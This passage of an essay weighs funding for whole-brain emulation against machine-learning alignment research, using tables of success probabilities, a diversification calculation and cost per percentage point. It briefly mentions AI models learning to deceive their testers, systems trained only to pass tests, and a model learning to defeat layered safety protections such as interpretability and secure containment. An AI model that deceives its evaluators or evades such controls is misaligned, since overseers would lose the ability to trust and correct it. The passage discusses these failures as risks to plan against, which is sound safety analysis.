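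Alignment agendas: 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 6%

The table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Emulation | Alignment agendas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 6% |
| Emulation's chance of technical success rises from 30% to 60% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Emulation is certain to succeed technically | 1% | 6% |
| An emulation that arrives in time is certain to make AI safer | 0.6% | 6% |
| Emulation's chance of arriving in time rises from 2% to 50% | 7.5% | 6% |
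| The alignment agendas' chance of technical success falls from 20% to 1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A clear goal should mainly raise the chance of technical success, but that hardly matters when emulation has only a 2% chance of arriving in time. Doubling the chance of technical success adds 0.3 percentage points, and even certain success leaves emulation far behind. If the chance of arriving in time were 50%, the same doubling would add 7.5 points, 25 times as much, and emulation would lead 15% to 6%.

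Goal clarity could also affect the last term in the product, the chance of making AI safer. With an unclear goal, a company is more likely to think it has aligned a system when it has only taught the system to pass tests. If this halved that chance for the alignment agendas, their total would fall to 3%, still ten times emulation's.

On these numbers, emulation needs a 40% chance of arriving in time to match alignment research. Few forecasts allow for that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, notes that prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. A long pause in AI development could give emulation enough time, but it would also give alignment researchers more time. If a pause raised their chance of succeeding in time from 60% to 90%, their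 total would be 9%, and emulation would need a 60% chance of arriving in time to match it.

The last row of the table represents the view that current methods almost certainly can't align a very capable AI. Emulation then looks as good as the alternatives, but only because both have a 0.3% chance of helping. Someone with that view has a stronger reason to campaign for a pause than to fund emulation without one.

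### Diversification

Emulation might still deserve funding because it could work if machine-learning alignment fails. Alignment training could fail because models learn to deceive their testers, and emulation could fail because the rules of synaptic plasticity are too complicated, but neither problem would affect the other approach. A donor who can't tell which obstacle is worse has some reason to support both approaches.

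If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one helps is

1 − (1 − 0.06) × (1 − 0.003) ≈ 6.28%

Emulation adds about 0.28 percentage points to the alignment agendas' 6%, assuming the two succeed independently. The result depends little on that assumption. Emulation would add its full 0.3 percentage points if it worked only where alignment research failed, and nothing if it worked only where alignment research also succeeded.

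The two approaches could also fail for some of the same reasons. Very rapid progress in AI would leave too little time for either, though it would hurt emulation more. Both would probably need help from AI systems in the later stages, and both could end with a few people controlling something extremely powerful.

Cost sets a tighter limit on the argument. If a human emulation costs $30 billion, within Schons's range of "tens of billions", and adds 0.28 percentage points, each point costs about $107 billion. Even if alignment research is also a poor investment, and another $1 billion would raise its chance of helping only from 6% to 6.1%, each point would cost $10 billion, less than a tenth as much.

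Emulation could still be a better investment than alignment research. If it had a 50% chance of arriving in time, it would add about 7 points, at roughly $4.3 billion each. Alignment research might also run out of good ways to spend money, especially if it is shorter of ideas than of staff or computing. If another $30 billion for alignment added less than 0.28 points, emulation would be the better investment even at $107 billion per point.

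Donors can also diversify more cheaply within machine learning. Interpretability might reveal deception that training failed to prevent, and secure computers might contain a deceptive model that interpretability missed. OpenAI already combines several layers of protection so that it relies less on any one of them. These layers could all fail if one model learned to defeat them. Emulation would be less exposed to that failure, but it would have to be ready by the time the layers failed.

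The diversification argument is more persuasive for emulating a fly or fish than for emulating a human, because about $100 million would be enough to test whether the approach works at all. The test would reduce the risk from AI only if someone later funded the rest of the programme and there was still time to finish it.
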